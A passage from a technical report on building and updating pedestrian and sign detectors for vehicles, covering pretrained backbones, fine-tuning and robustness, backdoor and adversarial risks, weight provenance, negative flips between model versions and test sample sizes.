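The DINOv3 paper reports a similar pattern on everyday photographs. Its detector combines a frozen backbone of seven billion weights with a trained head of 100 million. On the standard COCO test, the detector scored 65.6, against 65.4 for the best fine-tuned rival. On COCO-O, which has the same classes in six unfamiliar image styles, it scored 66.4, against 63.6 to 64.0 for the rivals its developers could test. The rivals were all smaller, and neither test evaluates driving perception.

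Using a public detector without training it on the task is a weaker option. *Beyond Boundaries* (2025) ran Grounding DINO, a public model that finds objects from a written description, on street scenes with simulated fog. It reached an mAP of 34.3, with 49.7 for cars but only 33.4 for pedestrians and 16.7 for riders. Combining it with a detector trained on street scenes gave better results than using it alone.

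The evidence on new locations comes from a competition in which a platform trained each team's detector on traffic-camera images that the team could not see. The test images were also hidden and included a city absent from the training data. Pham and colleagues found that the same detector reached an mAP of 39.30 when it started from weights pretrained on COCO, and 42.04 when it started from weights pretrained on 40,000 traffic images. For the traffic pretraining, they replaced all class labels with "object" because the source datasets disagreed about classes such as "car" and "van".

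Pham and colleagues attribute the gain to the amount of traffic data, but their smallest set, of 25,000 images, scored slightly higher (42.28). Changes in training resolution, which should matter little, also moved the score by several points, from 46.29 at 880 pixels to 42.95 at 960 and 47.53 at 1,080. A pretraining gain of less than three points is therefore uncertain without repeated runs. The team also scored 25 configurations on the full hidden test set, so its winning result of 47.53 is probably somewhat too high, for the reasons given in the previous section.

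Pham and colleagues lowered the score threshold to 0.02 because the detector gave low scores to real objects in the new city. They note that a common threshold of 0.25 would discard many of these objects, so the adjustment matters for a vehicle.

### How fine-tuning can remove robustness

Fine-tuning adapts the backbone to the training images, which can damage features that matter only in other conditions. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) explains how, with a proof for a simplified network. A small example shows the mechanism.

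Suppose a pedestrian produces a signal x₁ by day and x₂ at night. The pretrained backbone combines them into one feature, f = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1. The head multiplies f by a weight v, and the correct output is 2x₁ by day and 2x₂ at night. The weight v starts at a random value, say 0.5, and all the training images were taken by day.

If the developer fine-tunes the whole model in small steps, v and b₁ grow together until their product is 2, at about v = 1.29 and b₁ = 1.55, which makes the daytime output correct. But b₂ stays at 1, because no training image contains a night signal, so the output at night is 1.29x₂, or 36% too low. If the developer freezes the backbone and trains only the head, v rises to 2 and the output is correct in both conditions.

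The example assumes that the pretrained features are good. If they are not, freezing them preserves their faults, and the detector will perform worse than it would after fine-tuning. Whether to freeze or fine-tune therefore depends on the backbone and on how the training images differ from the conditions of use.

*SoMA* (2024) measured the effect on a driving detector. Each version used the same DINOv2 backbone and type of head, and was trained on clear daytime images. The unseen conditions were fog, rain at dusk, rain at night and clear nights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) changes the backbone only in a restricted way.

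| Training of the backbone | mAP, clear day | mAP, average of unseen conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 65.0 | 49.7 |
| All weights fine-tuned | 68.2 | 51.0 |
| LoRA | 69.6 | 53.3 |
| SoMA | 69.4 | 54.3 |

Full fine-tuning improved the detector's score over the frozen version by 3.2 points on clear days but by only 1.3 in the unseen conditions. The gains in fog and in rain at night were 0.3 points each, compared with 4.4 and 4.6 with SoMA. A developer who tested only on clear days would conclude that full fine-tuning had worked reasonably well.

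In other experiments, performance actually fell. In the hidden-city test, a small detector that started from COCO weights scored 26.72 after one pass through the training data and 23.24 after eight. In *ViCo3D* (2026), which added DINOv2 to a lidar detector, adapting the top four blocks of layers improved the results, while adapting 12 made them significantly worse. The paper attributes this to having too little task data to retrain so much of the network safely.

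A good result in fog is not evidence that a fine-tuned detector resists adversarial attacks. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) compared seven fine-tuning methods on six classification datasets. Performance on unfamiliar data closely followed ordinary accuracy, but higher accuracy consistently came with less resistance to adversarial examples.

### Ways to limit the loss

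The simplest measure is to train the head first and fine-tune the backbone afterwards. In the pedestrian example, the head already has v = 2 when fine-tuning starts, so the daytime error is zero and fine-tuning leaves b₁ at 1. The 2022 study found that this order gave better accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

Developers can also restrict how much of the backbone changes. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds a correction, BA, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix and a rank-16 correction, developers train 32,768 numbers instead of about a million. After training, they can add the correction to W, so the finished network is no slower. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) likewise found that LoRA outperformed full fine-tuning on a different task, detecting manipulated photographs, and held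 up better when the images were degraded.

SoMA chooses the correction more carefully by splitting each matrix into components, ranking them by size, and training only the smallest. Large components tend to hold general features that many classes share, while small ones tend to hold details such as textures. SoMA also freezes the early layers, which turn images from very different conditions into similar features.

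GIFT instead rotates the weights by multiplying them by matrices of the form H = I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a unit vector learned in training. These matrices preserve lengths and angles, and so preserve the relations among the pretrained weights. GIFT then relaxes this constraint by rescaling individual features to suit the task. In unseen weather, it scored 59.4, compared with 54.1 for the frozen detector and 58.6 for rotation alone.

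The explanation that robustness depends on preserving these relations is less well supported than the scores. GIFT measured how much three methods distorted the features. Its own method distorted the angles least, but a method called Cauvis distorted them more than LoRA did and still scored higher in bad weather (57.5 against 54.9). This comparison is rough because the distortion measurements and the weather scores come from different image sets.

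Another method averages the pretrained and fine-tuned weights: W = (1 − α)W_pretrained + αW_fine-tuned, with α between 0 and 1. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) reports that this gave a good balance between performance on familiar and unfamiliar data for CLIP, a public model that matches images with text. A new detection head has no pretrained counterpart, so a developer could average only the backbone weights and would have to check that the head still works with the averaged backbone.

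All these methods have settings, such as α, the rank or the number of training passes. A developer who chooses them using clear-weather images will tend to favour large changes to the backbone. The developer therefore needs a development set that includes bad weather and new places and is separate from the final test set.

### Faults that come with the weights

Any detector built on a pretrained model can inherit the gaps in that model's training data. If the pretraining images contained few wheelchair users, for example, the model's features may represent them poorly. Fine-tuning can correct this only if the task data contain enough wheelchair users. If both datasets have the same gap, a test set drawn from the same sources will probably have it too, and the average score will look normal.

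GIFT's example images show what an inherited fault might look like. In fog, on a rainy night and on a clear night, the frozen DINOv2 detector reported a person who was not there. Cauvis, which adapts the same backbone, made the same kind of error, while GIFT did not. These are a few selected images, and the detection head could also have caused the errors. To check whether the backbone is responsible, a developer can train a detector with a different backbone on the same data and compare the errors slice by slice. Errors that disappear probably came from the original backbone.

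Public models can also pass on errors through labels. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) uses SAM3, a public model that outlines objects, to label driving images taken in bad weather, and then trains other detectors on these labels. A detector can pick up SAM3's errors this way even if it shares none of SAM3's weights. If SAM3 misses pedestrians in heavy rain, for example, the detector learns to treat them as background. Pham and colleagues tried a similar approach with another public model and found that the labels often needed extensive correction by hand. People should label the test images independently, because a test with the same faulty labels would count the detector's misses as correct.

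A planted trigger, or backdoor, is a deliberate fault that makes a network misbehave only when a chosen pattern appears. Anyone who trains the network or alters its weights can add one. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated this with a US traffic sign network that identified a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the sign carried a particular sticker. The backdoor partly survived retraining for another task, and the sticker still reduced accuracy by 25% on average.

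Ordinary tests do not reveal a trigger, because the test images do not contain it. Defenders search for a small pattern that changes the output on many unrelated images, or for parts of the network that are inactive on normal images but respond strongly to a few unusual ones. Each search relies on assumptions about the trigger, such as its size. Detectors are harder to search than classifiers because a trigger could have more kinds of effect, such as making the detector miss an object, report one that is not there, or put one in the wrong place. A search that finds nothing therefore makes some triggers less likely but cannot rule out a backdoor in the weights.

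Freezing the backbone preserves the pretrained model's robustness, but it also preserves any trigger in the frozen layers. Extensive fine-tuning on clean data may weaken a trigger, but it risks losing robustness. Developers should search for triggers in both the downloaded weights and the finished detector, because a trigger with no visible effect on one may affect the other.

### What public weights allow outsiders to check

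When weights are public, people other than the developer can test them. DINOv3's developers could not measure the robustness of a rival model, InternImage-G, because its detection model was unreleased. Only InternImage-G's own developers have reported its standard COCO score. DINOv2's weights are public, and separate teams have tested the backbone and described its faults, including artefacts in the maps that show which parts of an image it responds to. A developer who builds on DINOv2 can look for these faults from the start.

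A common starting point also helps readers detect unfair comparisons. GIFT lists its own score of 57.0 in unseen weather beside 35.6 for SoMA, with the same type of detection head. In SoMA's own table, the 35.6 belongs to a detector with ResNet101, a much smaller and older backbone. GIFT also lists SoMA at 54.3 and a frozen DINOv2 at 54.1, but these figures come from detectors with different heads, so the 0.2-point difference does not measure SoMA's improvement. SoMA's gain over its own frozen baseline of 49.7 was 4.6 points, not far from GIFT's gain of 5.3.

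The same figures show that testing a public backbone reveals little about the finished detector. A frozen DINOv2 scored 49.7 with one detection head and 54.1 with another in the same four weather conditions, and fine-tuning changed the score by several more points. The detector in a vehicle has a private head, private fine-tuning data and its own thresholds, and outsiders who test only the public backbone can't measure their effects.

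Developers also cannot tell from public weights which images the model was trained on. If those images included the developer's test images, the test score may be too high. Hendrycks and colleagues had the pretraining data, so they could check for a related problem. They removed 153 classes related to the test task and trained again. Accuracy under attack fell by only about one percentage point, which showed that most of the benefit of pretraining did not come from having seen similar objects. Developers who have only the weights cannot repeat that experiment.

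Developers can ensure that test images were not in the pretraining data by recording new ones, in new places, after the weights were published. Hidden test data, as in the traffic-camera competition, offer similar protection if the images have never been public.

### Attackers can study the same weights

The main argument against public weights is that attackers can use them to prepare attacks on products built from them. Knowing the weights makes attacks very effective. In experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, a normally trained classifier was correct on 96% of ordinary images but on none of the images altered by an attacker who could use its weights. Someone attacking a private detector knows only part of the network, so the attack's success depends on how well it transfers from the public model to the fine-tuned one.

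A detector with a frozen backbone may be especially exposed to attack. If a developer followed the DINOv3 recipe and kept the head private, about 99% of the detector's weights would still be public. The methods that best preserve robustness to weather also leave the attacker with the closest copy of the detector. Full fine-tuning makes the detector differ more from the public model but does not guarantee protection. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) lists the transfer of attacks between fine-tuned models as an open question.

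The usual reply is that secrecy is weak protection. Every vehicle carries a copy of the detector, which a determined attacker may extract, and an attacker without a copy can still observe what the detector does and train a substitute. Public weights give defenders the same chance as attackers to find weaknesses, and they allow more people to look. This reply is stronger for faults in the backbone, which many people can examine, than for faults that arise in private fine-tuning, which only the developer can defend against.

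A developer can measure how vulnerable a particular detector is to attacks based on its public backbone. Testers use only the public backbone to prepare altered images, then run them through the private detector. They compare the misses with those caused by random changes of the same size and by an attack that uses the private weights. If random changes hide 2 stop signs out of 100, the attack based on public weights hides 60, and the attack based on private weights hides 90, then the private part of the detector provides little protection. Tests with printed patterns and a real camera should follow, because distance, angle and lighting can weaken an attack that works on digital images.

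### The reused truck network

In Hawkins's stop-sign example, the developers started from a network that had been used in an autonomous truck, not from a public model. The justification is that the driving scenes are "sufficiently similar for both vehicles". Hawkins infers from this that the old weights are close enough to the ones the new vehicle needs to make training faster "without compromising the ML safety requirements". The example includes no measurements to support either the similarity or the inference.

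Starting from a pretrained model plausibly speeds up training, which matches what He and colleagues found. The finished detector's safety has to be judged by its behaviour. The distance between two sets of weights is a poor guide to safety, because a small change in weights can alter an important detection and two very different networks can behave alike.

The scenes may also differ more than the example suggests. Suppose the centre of a stop sign is 2.5 m above the road and 10 m from the camera. The sign is level with a truck camera mounted at 2.5 m, but about 7 degrees above a car camera mounted at 1.3 m. The truck camera also has a view over parked cars that would hide part of the sign from the car camera. If the truck drove mostly on motorways, its network may have learned little about small signs in narrow streets. Hawkins requires training images that match the car's camera and its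 mounting position, but this requirement applies only to the new data, not to the images used to train the truck network.

The developer could support the claim with a controlled comparison, training the same network design on the same new data from three starting points: the truck weights, public weights and random weights. Each start needs several runs, and the random start needs longer training. The developer then compares missed signs, false signs and position errors, over whole approaches and for each slice. The slices where car and truck differ are the most informative, such as nearby signs seen from below and signs behind parked vehicles. Reusing the truck weights is reasonable if they do at least as well in all of these slices, but it compromises safety if it saves time and leads to more missed half-hidden signs.

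The truck's records are just as important. The developer needs to know which images were used to train the truck network, what failures it had in service and how engineers responded to them. Known failures belong in the new detector's permanent tests. The developer also has to check that the truck's training images do not overlap with the new verification set, since even an independent team could build that set from recordings used to train the truck network.

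A company that reuses its own network may answer these questions better than one that downloads public weights, because it can have the full training records. However, outsiders can't check the old network or the company's claim about it. The example includes separate verification of the finished detector, which gives some protection against a poor starting point. But that verification concentrates on the listed conditions, and a weakness inherited from the truck's network could lie outside them.

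### Controls on versions and origin

A developer should use one fixed version of the weights and keep its own copy. Training scripts often download a model by name, and the publisher may replace the file behind that name. Two runs of the same script could then start from different weights without anyone noticing.

A cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents, reveals such a change because altering even one weight produces a different hash. The developer compares the file's hash with one that the publisher has released through a separate channel, and repeats the check before each training run. A match shows that the file is the one the publisher released, but not that the publisher trained the model well or that the weights contain no trigger. Files in some model formats can also run code when opened, so formats that store only numbers are safer.

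The provenance record describes where a model came from and what the developer did to it. For a detector built on public weights, it should cover the following.

| Item | Why the developer needs it |
|---|---|
| Publisher, version, date and hash of the weights | to find every product affected by a newly discovered fault |
| What the publisher discloses about the pretraining data | to look for gaps and for overlap with the test images |
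| Image size, colour processing and software versions | to reproduce the features that the head learned to use |
| Fine-tuning data, frozen layers, settings and random seed | to repeat the training and explain differences between versions |
| Models that produced any of the labels | to trace labelling errors |
| Hash of the finished detector | to confirm that the vehicle runs the version that was tested |

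When the publisher releases a new version of the pretrained model, developers can stay with the old one. Switching produces a new detector, even if the head, the task data and the training settings are unchanged. The new detector can disrupt the parts of the system that use its output, as in the retraining experiment by Li, Xiao and colleagues, so developers have to repeat the full set of tests, including those for bad weather, known failures, attacks and the whole vehicle.

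A fault in the old pretrained weights can force the developer to replace them. The developer can use the provenance record to find the affected detectors, but cannot just install the publisher's corrected backbone beneath the existing head, because the head was trained on the old backbone's features. The developer has to fine-tune again from the corrected weights. Until the new detector passes its tests, the vehicles either keep running the faulty one or operate under tighter restrictions.

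## Errors the new model makes that the old one did not

Summary scores such as mAP hide negative flips, cases that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong, because developers calculate the scores for each model separately. To find negative flips, developers have to run both models on the same test cases and compare the results for each one.

### The negative flip rate

The negative flip rate (NFR) is

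NFR = negative flips / all test cases

A positive flip is the reverse, a case that the new model corrects. The positive flip rate has the same denominator, so

new error rate = old error rate + NFR − positive flip rate

If the error rate falls from 10% to 8%, the new model may have corrected 2% of cases and made no new errors, or corrected 7% and made new errors on 5%.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong et al., 2020) made the first systematic measurement of negative flips in image classification. It compared two ResNet-152 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Both classified 78.3% of the ImageNet validation images correctly, but they disagreed on 10.4% of them. Because their accuracy was equal, positive and negative flips must balance, which gives a negative flip rate of 5.2%, or slightly less if the two networks sometimes gave different wrong answers. Replacing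 AlexNet, a much older and weaker design, with ResNet-152 greatly reduced the error rate but still produced about 3% negative flips.

*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) described "regression faults" in retrained networks. These faults appeared within groups of networks even though retraining improved the groups on average.

Less accurate models have more room for negative flips, so Yan and colleagues also define a relative rate:

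relative NFR = NFR / [(1 − old error rate) × new error rate]

The relative NFR is the measured NFR divided by the NFR expected if the two models' errors were independent. Two copies of a smaller network, ResNet-18, trained separately on the same data, had error rates of 30.24% and 30.29%. Independent errors would have given an NFR of 21.1%. The measured NFR was 6.44%, so the relative rate was about 30%. The two networks misclassified many of the same images, but their errors were far from identical.

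### An example with 10,000 pedestrian encounters

Suppose a developer tests an old and a new detector on 10,000 recorded encounters with pedestrians, 1,000 of them at night. Both models detect the pedestrian in 9,460 encounters and both miss the pedestrian in 440. The table shows the other 100, in which only one model detects the pedestrian.

| | All | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
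| Found only by the new model | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Found only by the old model | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Change in misses | −20 | −35 | +15 |

Misses fall from 500 to 480 overall, but the new model's negative flip rate is 0.17% by day and 2.5% at night. Night driving accounts for a tenth of the encounters but more than half of the negative flips. The counts are small, so the difference may be partly due to chance. If it is real, the developer has to decide whether the gain by day justifies the loss at night.

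Nobody could have detected the problem from the totals alone, because a new model that found the same 9,500 pedestrians as the old one and 20 more would also miss 480, with no negative flips.

### Why retraining moves the errors

Training starts from random weights and processes the images in random order, so different runs produce models that have a similar average error but fail on different images. *ELODI* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) examined this through the network's logits, the raw scores it gives each class before it picks the highest. In some negative flips, where the new model misclassifies an image that the old one got right, the old model had only narrowly favoured the correct class. In others, the old model had clearly favoured it, but the logits differed so much between the two models that another class scored highest in the new one.

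A new model can make errors that the old one did not even when both start from the same pretrained weights. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned two networks from the same ImageNet weights on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, and measured a negative flip rate (NFR) of 7.77%, meaning that the old network was right and the new one wrong on 7.77% of the images. They also found negative flips when they trained the new model starting from the old model's weights.

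Detectors vary between training runs too. In *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (2026), five runs of one small detector differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. The best run scored 1.08 percentage points above the five-run average. The groups of models compared in the study spanned only 1.54 points, so the seed could explain all the differences between them. The same weights also scored 0.845 with one evaluation program and 0.8357 with another.

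A developer should therefore score both models with the same program and train the new design several times. The developer can also retrain the old design with a new seed and count its negative flips against the model in service, to measure how many flips retraining causes by itself. If a new design produces many more, the design or its data is probably responsible.

### Matching the boxes of two detectors

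A classifier gives one answer per image, so finding its negative flips is simple. Two detectors may report different numbers of boxes in different places, so it is not obvious which boxes to compare. *Differences in Detection* (Theodoridis, Schilling and Maucher, 2026) matches each detector's boxes to the labelled objects instead of to each other. Adapted for a vehicle, the procedure has four steps.

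1. Run both detectors on the same labelled images, and discard boxes below the score threshold that each detector would use in the vehicle.
2. Match each detector's boxes to the labelled objects, starting with the highest score. A box matches an object if it has the right class and enough overlap (IoU), and each object can have only one match.
3. Sort the objects into four groups: found by both models, only by the old one, only by the new one, or by neither.
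4. For each object that only the old model found, record whether the new model gave it the wrong class, placed the box badly or reported nothing.

The first step adds a score threshold to the matching used for mAP. That matching keeps low-scoring boxes, so without the threshold, a pedestrian whose box scored 0.05 could count as found even though the vehicle would ignore the box.

Theodoridis and colleagues compared two versions of the Mask R-CNN detector with different backbones on COCO's 5,000 validation images. One version had slightly higher mAP and much higher recall, but it still missed objects that the other found. They also ran one detector on clean images and on the same images with added noise. The noise caused many misses, but the detector also found some objects that it had missed on the clean images. Some of the differences in which objects two models detect may be just as accidental.

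The method doesn't cover false detections, because they have no labelled object to match. Matching the two models' false boxes to each other is ambiguous. For example, if the old model outputs one large pedestrian box on a poster and the new model outputs two small ones in the same place, the new model has made zero, one or two new errors, depending on the matching rule. A developer can instead compare the number of false detections per hour in each slice, then review the new model's false boxes in places where the old one detected nothing.

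### Score thresholds and tracking

Some negative flips appear only because the new model gives lower scores than the old one and the threshold has stayed the same. They disappear if the developer lowers the threshold to suit the new model.

Missing labels in the training data can shift a detector's scores. *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* (2018) compared a detector trained on complete labels with one trained after removing 30% of them. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the gap in mAP was small and the order of the detections was largely intact, but the scores had changed. The paper recommends setting the score threshold separately for each class when labels are missing. When replacing a model, the developer can first set the new model's score thresholds so that it produces as many false detections per hour as the old one, then count negative flips. The developer should use separate data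 for these two steps.

The overlap limit has a similar effect. If the old model's box has an IoU of 0.51 and the new model's has 0.49, a limit of 0.5 makes this a negative flip, although the vehicle would probably respond the same way to both. Repeating the count at several limits shows how many flips come from such small differences.

Single frames are also a poor basis for comparison, because even one detector is inconsistent from frame to frame. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2022) shows two nearly identical images taken 0.03 s apart. Mask R-CNN detects a man but misses a woman in the first image, and does the reverse in the second. If the first result came from the old model and the second from the new, the change would look like one negative and one positive flip.

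For a system with a tracker, it makes more sense to compare whole encounters than single frames. Suppose the old model misses 14 scattered frames during an approach and the new model misses 14 in a row, which is enough for a crash in the calculation by Salay and colleagues. The encounter is then a negative flip, even though recall is the same. If both models miss a few scattered frames, but different ones, there are several negative flips when comparing frames and none when comparing encounters.

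### How far the results for classifiers apply to detectors

As with classifiers, detectors with similar scores can fail on different cases. Theodoridis and colleagues observed this for two different backbones. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) created variants of the YOLOv3 detector by randomly switching off parts of the network. The variants disagreed about the boxes around people in 30–50% of COCO samples. This is not a negative flip rate, because a disagreement may not be a case that the old model got right and the new one got wrong, and an image with many people offers many chances to disagree. The experiment left out retrained detectors because training them would have taken too long.

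NFRs measured on ImageNet do not carry over to pedestrian detectors, so a developer has to measure the rate for each pair of detectors. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, some of them very similar breeds of dog, and the networks tested on it got 20–30% of images wrong. NFR cannot exceed the new model's error rate, so a detector that misses 5% of pedestrians cannot have an NFR above 5%. Zhao and colleagues measured an NFR of 0.93% for a text classifier with only four classes and an error rate of about 6%, but its relative rate was still 17%.

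The new model can also be less robust than the old one even when results on ordinary images are unchanged. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) uses the term "robustness negative flip" for a case where the old model withstood an attack on an image but the new one does not. Similarly, both models may detect a pedestrian in clear weather, but only the old one may detect her in fog. The comparison therefore needs to include attacks and bad-weather tests as well as ordinary images.

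### Copying the old model where it was right

Developers can reduce negative flips during training by penalising the new model for departing from the old one. The method that Yan and colleagues propose, focal distillation, adds a second term to the usual training error. For each training image, this term is

(α + β·c) × ½‖z_new − z_old‖²

where z_new and z_old are the two models' logits, and c is 1 if the old model classified the image correctly and 0 if it did not. The weight α applies to every image, and β adds weight to the images that the old model got right. The table shows the effect when ResNet-18 replaces another ResNet-18 trained on the same data.

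| α | β | NFR | New model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.44% | 30.29% |
| 0 | 1 | 5.25% | 31.52% |
| 1 | 0 | 3.90% | 31.12% |
| 1 | 5 | 2.35% | 30.47% |
| 1 | 20 | 6.94% | 33.55% |

The best setting cut negative flips by more than 60% and raised the error rate by only 0.18 points. Putting too much weight on the old model's correct answers increased both. The extra computing is modest, since the old model only has to process the training images. The finished network runs as fast as before.

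Focal distillation reduces accuracy more when the new model is much better than the old one. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, the old network, trained on half the data, had an error rate of 34.3%. A larger network trained on all the data had an error rate of 24.7% with normal training but 33.1% with focal distillation, which removed nearly all the improvement. In a similar test by Yan and colleagues, focal distillation raised the new model's error rate by less, from 23.8% to 27.9%.

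Li, Fan and Liu (2025), in *Towards regression testing and regression-free update for deep learning systems*, also train the new model to imitate the old one, and add a measure to protect accuracy. On small image datasets, they reduced the average regression rate from 1.53% to 0.69% after a change of random seed.

If the old and new networks have the same design, developers can average their weights, much as they can average pretrained and fine-tuned weights. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) takes this approach. The result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than either original, but the experiments again concern classification.

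### Ensembles and ELODI

Averaging the outputs of several networks, called an ensemble, reduces the random part of the difference between two models. If the logits of a single network vary around a mean μ with variance σ², the average of m independently trained networks has variance σ²/m. With 16 networks, the typical deviation is a quarter as large. When the old and new ensembles use the same design, they share the same μ, so their outputs move closer together as m grows. When the designs differ, so do their means, and some negative flips remain however large the ensembles are.

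Yan and colleagues replaced one ensemble of 16 ResNet-18 networks with another. The negative flip rate (NFR), the share of images that the old model classified correctly and the new one did not, was 1.70%, compared with 6.44% for single networks. The error rate fell from about 30% to 26%. But the system has to run all 16 networks on every image, which is rarely practical in a vehicle.

ELODI moves most of this computation from the vehicle to training. The developer trains eight copies of the new design with different starting weights and averages their logits. A single network of the same design then learns to reproduce the ten highest average logits for each image. Only this network runs in the vehicle. For a change from ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50, ELODI reduced the negative flip rate from 4.30% to 2.11% and the new model's error rate from 24.66% to 23.10%.

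These figures assume that the developer trained the old model with ELODI too. For an old model trained in the ordinary way, Zhao and colleagues added a term that also pulls the new model towards the old one, and got an NFR of about 2.5%. ELODI suits systems whose model will be replaced many times. In a series of three models trained with ELODI, the NFR between any two was at most 2.25%, compared with 3.92–4.41% after ordinary training.

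This method requires eight extra training runs for every replacement, plus the computing needed to run all eight networks while the final one learns. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) describes a simpler option for language models, in which the developer trains several networks and keeps the most central one. In the experiments, that network had about as few negative flips as an ensemble, with similar accuracy.

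### Adding new classes

When a developer retrains a detector to recognise e-scooter riders as a separate class, the new model may give that label to some pedestrians whom the old model labelled correctly. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) attributes such errors partly to smaller margins. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. If a pedestrian has a logit of 5 for "pedestrian" and the next highest is 3 for "e-scooter rider", the margin is 2.

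The method adds a constant k to the logits of all new classes during training. With k = 1.5, the e-scooter logit in the example rises from 3 to 4.5 and the margin shrinks to 0.5, so the network has to separate the two classes more clearly to reduce its training error. The developer removes k when the model is in use, which leaves the old classes with a wider margin.

This alone would make the network worse at recognising the new classes, so the method also applies focal distillation from both the old model and an ordinary new model trained on all the classes.

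In the main test, the old model covered 500 ImageNet classes and the new one covered all 1,000. The method reduced the negative flip rate (NFR) on the old classes from 9.15% to 6.09%, compared with 7.61% for ELODI. The error rate over all classes barely changed, from 32.88% to 32.76%. Another version of the method had a lower NFR, 6.02%, but a higher error rate, 34.12%.

The developer has to train one additional network and find a good value of k, which was 4 for one dataset and 1.5 for the other. On the old classes, the new model made slightly fewer errors than the old one (24.68% against 25.55%), but it got 6% of those images wrong that the old model had classified correctly.

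### Repairing a few weights

Another approach is to keep the old network and change only the weights responsible for a known fault. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2025) tests this at Fujitsu on a network that sorts pictures of cars into seven classes. The company had collected 10,186 images for security applications.

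The tool first looks for weights that strongly influence the results on the failed images but not on the correctly classified ones, then searches for new values for them. The score for each attempt rises with the share of failed images it repairs and the share of correct images that stay correct. A factor α sets how much the second share counts. The team tried 66 combinations of settings and ran each one ten times.

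The repair for partly hidden cars did not lower overall accuracy, but the model got some cases wrong that it had previously gotten right. For a group of front and back views, the team found settings that caused no such regressions, but accuracy rose only slightly, and even less when these views had been rare in the original training data. When the team required no regressions on either the training or the test images, the tool typically repaired one image or none.

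The number of regressions rose when the search checked 1,000 correct images instead of 500, probably because the score uses the share of images that stay correct. At α = 6, one regression lowers the score by 6/500, or 0.012, with 500 images, but by only 0.006 with 1,000.

The search avoids retraining the whole network, but finding suitable settings takes many runs. All repairs count equally in the score, so the search favours easy cases over rare or important ones. A repair that causes no regressions on the test images may still cause some on new images, because only a mathematical proof can guarantee a limit on the change.

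### When closeness to the old model preserves its faults

The simplest way to avoid negative flips is to keep the old model, but that also keeps all its errors. Any method that makes the new model behave more like the old one risks preserving some of those errors. If the old detector gives low scores to wheelchair users, a new detector that learns to reproduce those scores may miss these people too.

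The published figures show how large the effect can be. The positive flip rates in the table are calculated from the error rates and the NFR, using the equation given earlier. For margin-preserving training, these rates cover only the old classes.

| Method and update | Negative flips, without → with | Positive flips, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Focal distillation, ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | 4.89% → 2.92% | 9.28% → 6.63% |
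| ELODI, ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | 4.30% → 2.11% | 9.88% → 9.96% |
| Margin-preserving training, 500 to 1,000 classes | 9.15% → 6.09% | 6.30% → 6.96% |

Focal distillation prevented new errors on about 2% of images but lost corrections of the old model's errors on 2.7%. ELODI roughly halved the new errors without reducing the corrections, probably because the new model learns mainly from other networks of the same design. With margin-preserving training, the new model also learns from an ordinary new model, and corrections increased slightly.

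Focal distillation partly addresses the objection by giving more weight to images that the old model got right. At the best setting, the new model is still trained to imitate the old one on its errors, with a weight of 1 compared with 6 on the images it got right. Dropping imitation of the errors altogether (α = 0, β = 1) worked much less well, with an NFR of 5.25%. A developer could remove the imitation term only for slices where the old model is known to be weak, such as images of wheelchair users, and keep it for the rest.

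Other selective methods keep both models and choose between their answers. *Improving Prediction Backward-Compatiblility in NLP Model Upgrade with Gated Fusion* (2023) does this for language tasks with a gate that combines the old and new models. In *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021), Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues use the models' past accuracy to calculate how likely each answer is to be correct. They replace the old answer only if the new one is more likely to be correct by a set factor, which reflects how much worse a negative flip is than a missed correction.

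For example, suppose the old model is right 90% of the time and the new one 95%, both for images with a pedestrian and for images without one. The old model reports no pedestrian and the new one reports a pedestrian. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand and the models' errors are independent, the odds that there is a pedestrian are

(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.90) ≈ 2.1

or a probability of about 68%. With a factor of 10, one of the settings that Träuble and colleagues use, the system would keep the old answer and ignore a pedestrian who is probably there.

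That factor may suit labels in a photo collection, the kind of use the method addresses. In a vehicle, the penalty for an error has to depend on its type. If missing a pedestrian is ten times as bad as reporting one who isn't there, the system should report a pedestrian whenever the probability exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. The calculation also assumes independent errors, but the relative flip rates show that models tend to fail on the same difficult images. And because a vehicle constantly receives new images, it would have to run both networks on every frame.

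## How much testing a safety claim needs

Flip counts describe encounters a developer has already recorded, but a release decision depends on how often the new model will fail in new ones. The rarer those failures must be, the more testing it takes to show that the model meets the requirement.

### A test without failures

A developer wants to claim that a detector misses the pedestrian in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters. If the true probability of a miss is p and the encounters are independent, the probability of n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer chooses n so that a detector exactly at the limit (p = 0.0001) would pass by luck only 5% of the time:

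n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) = 29,956

Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, n is roughly 3/p, and a limit ten times as strict needs ten times as many encounters.

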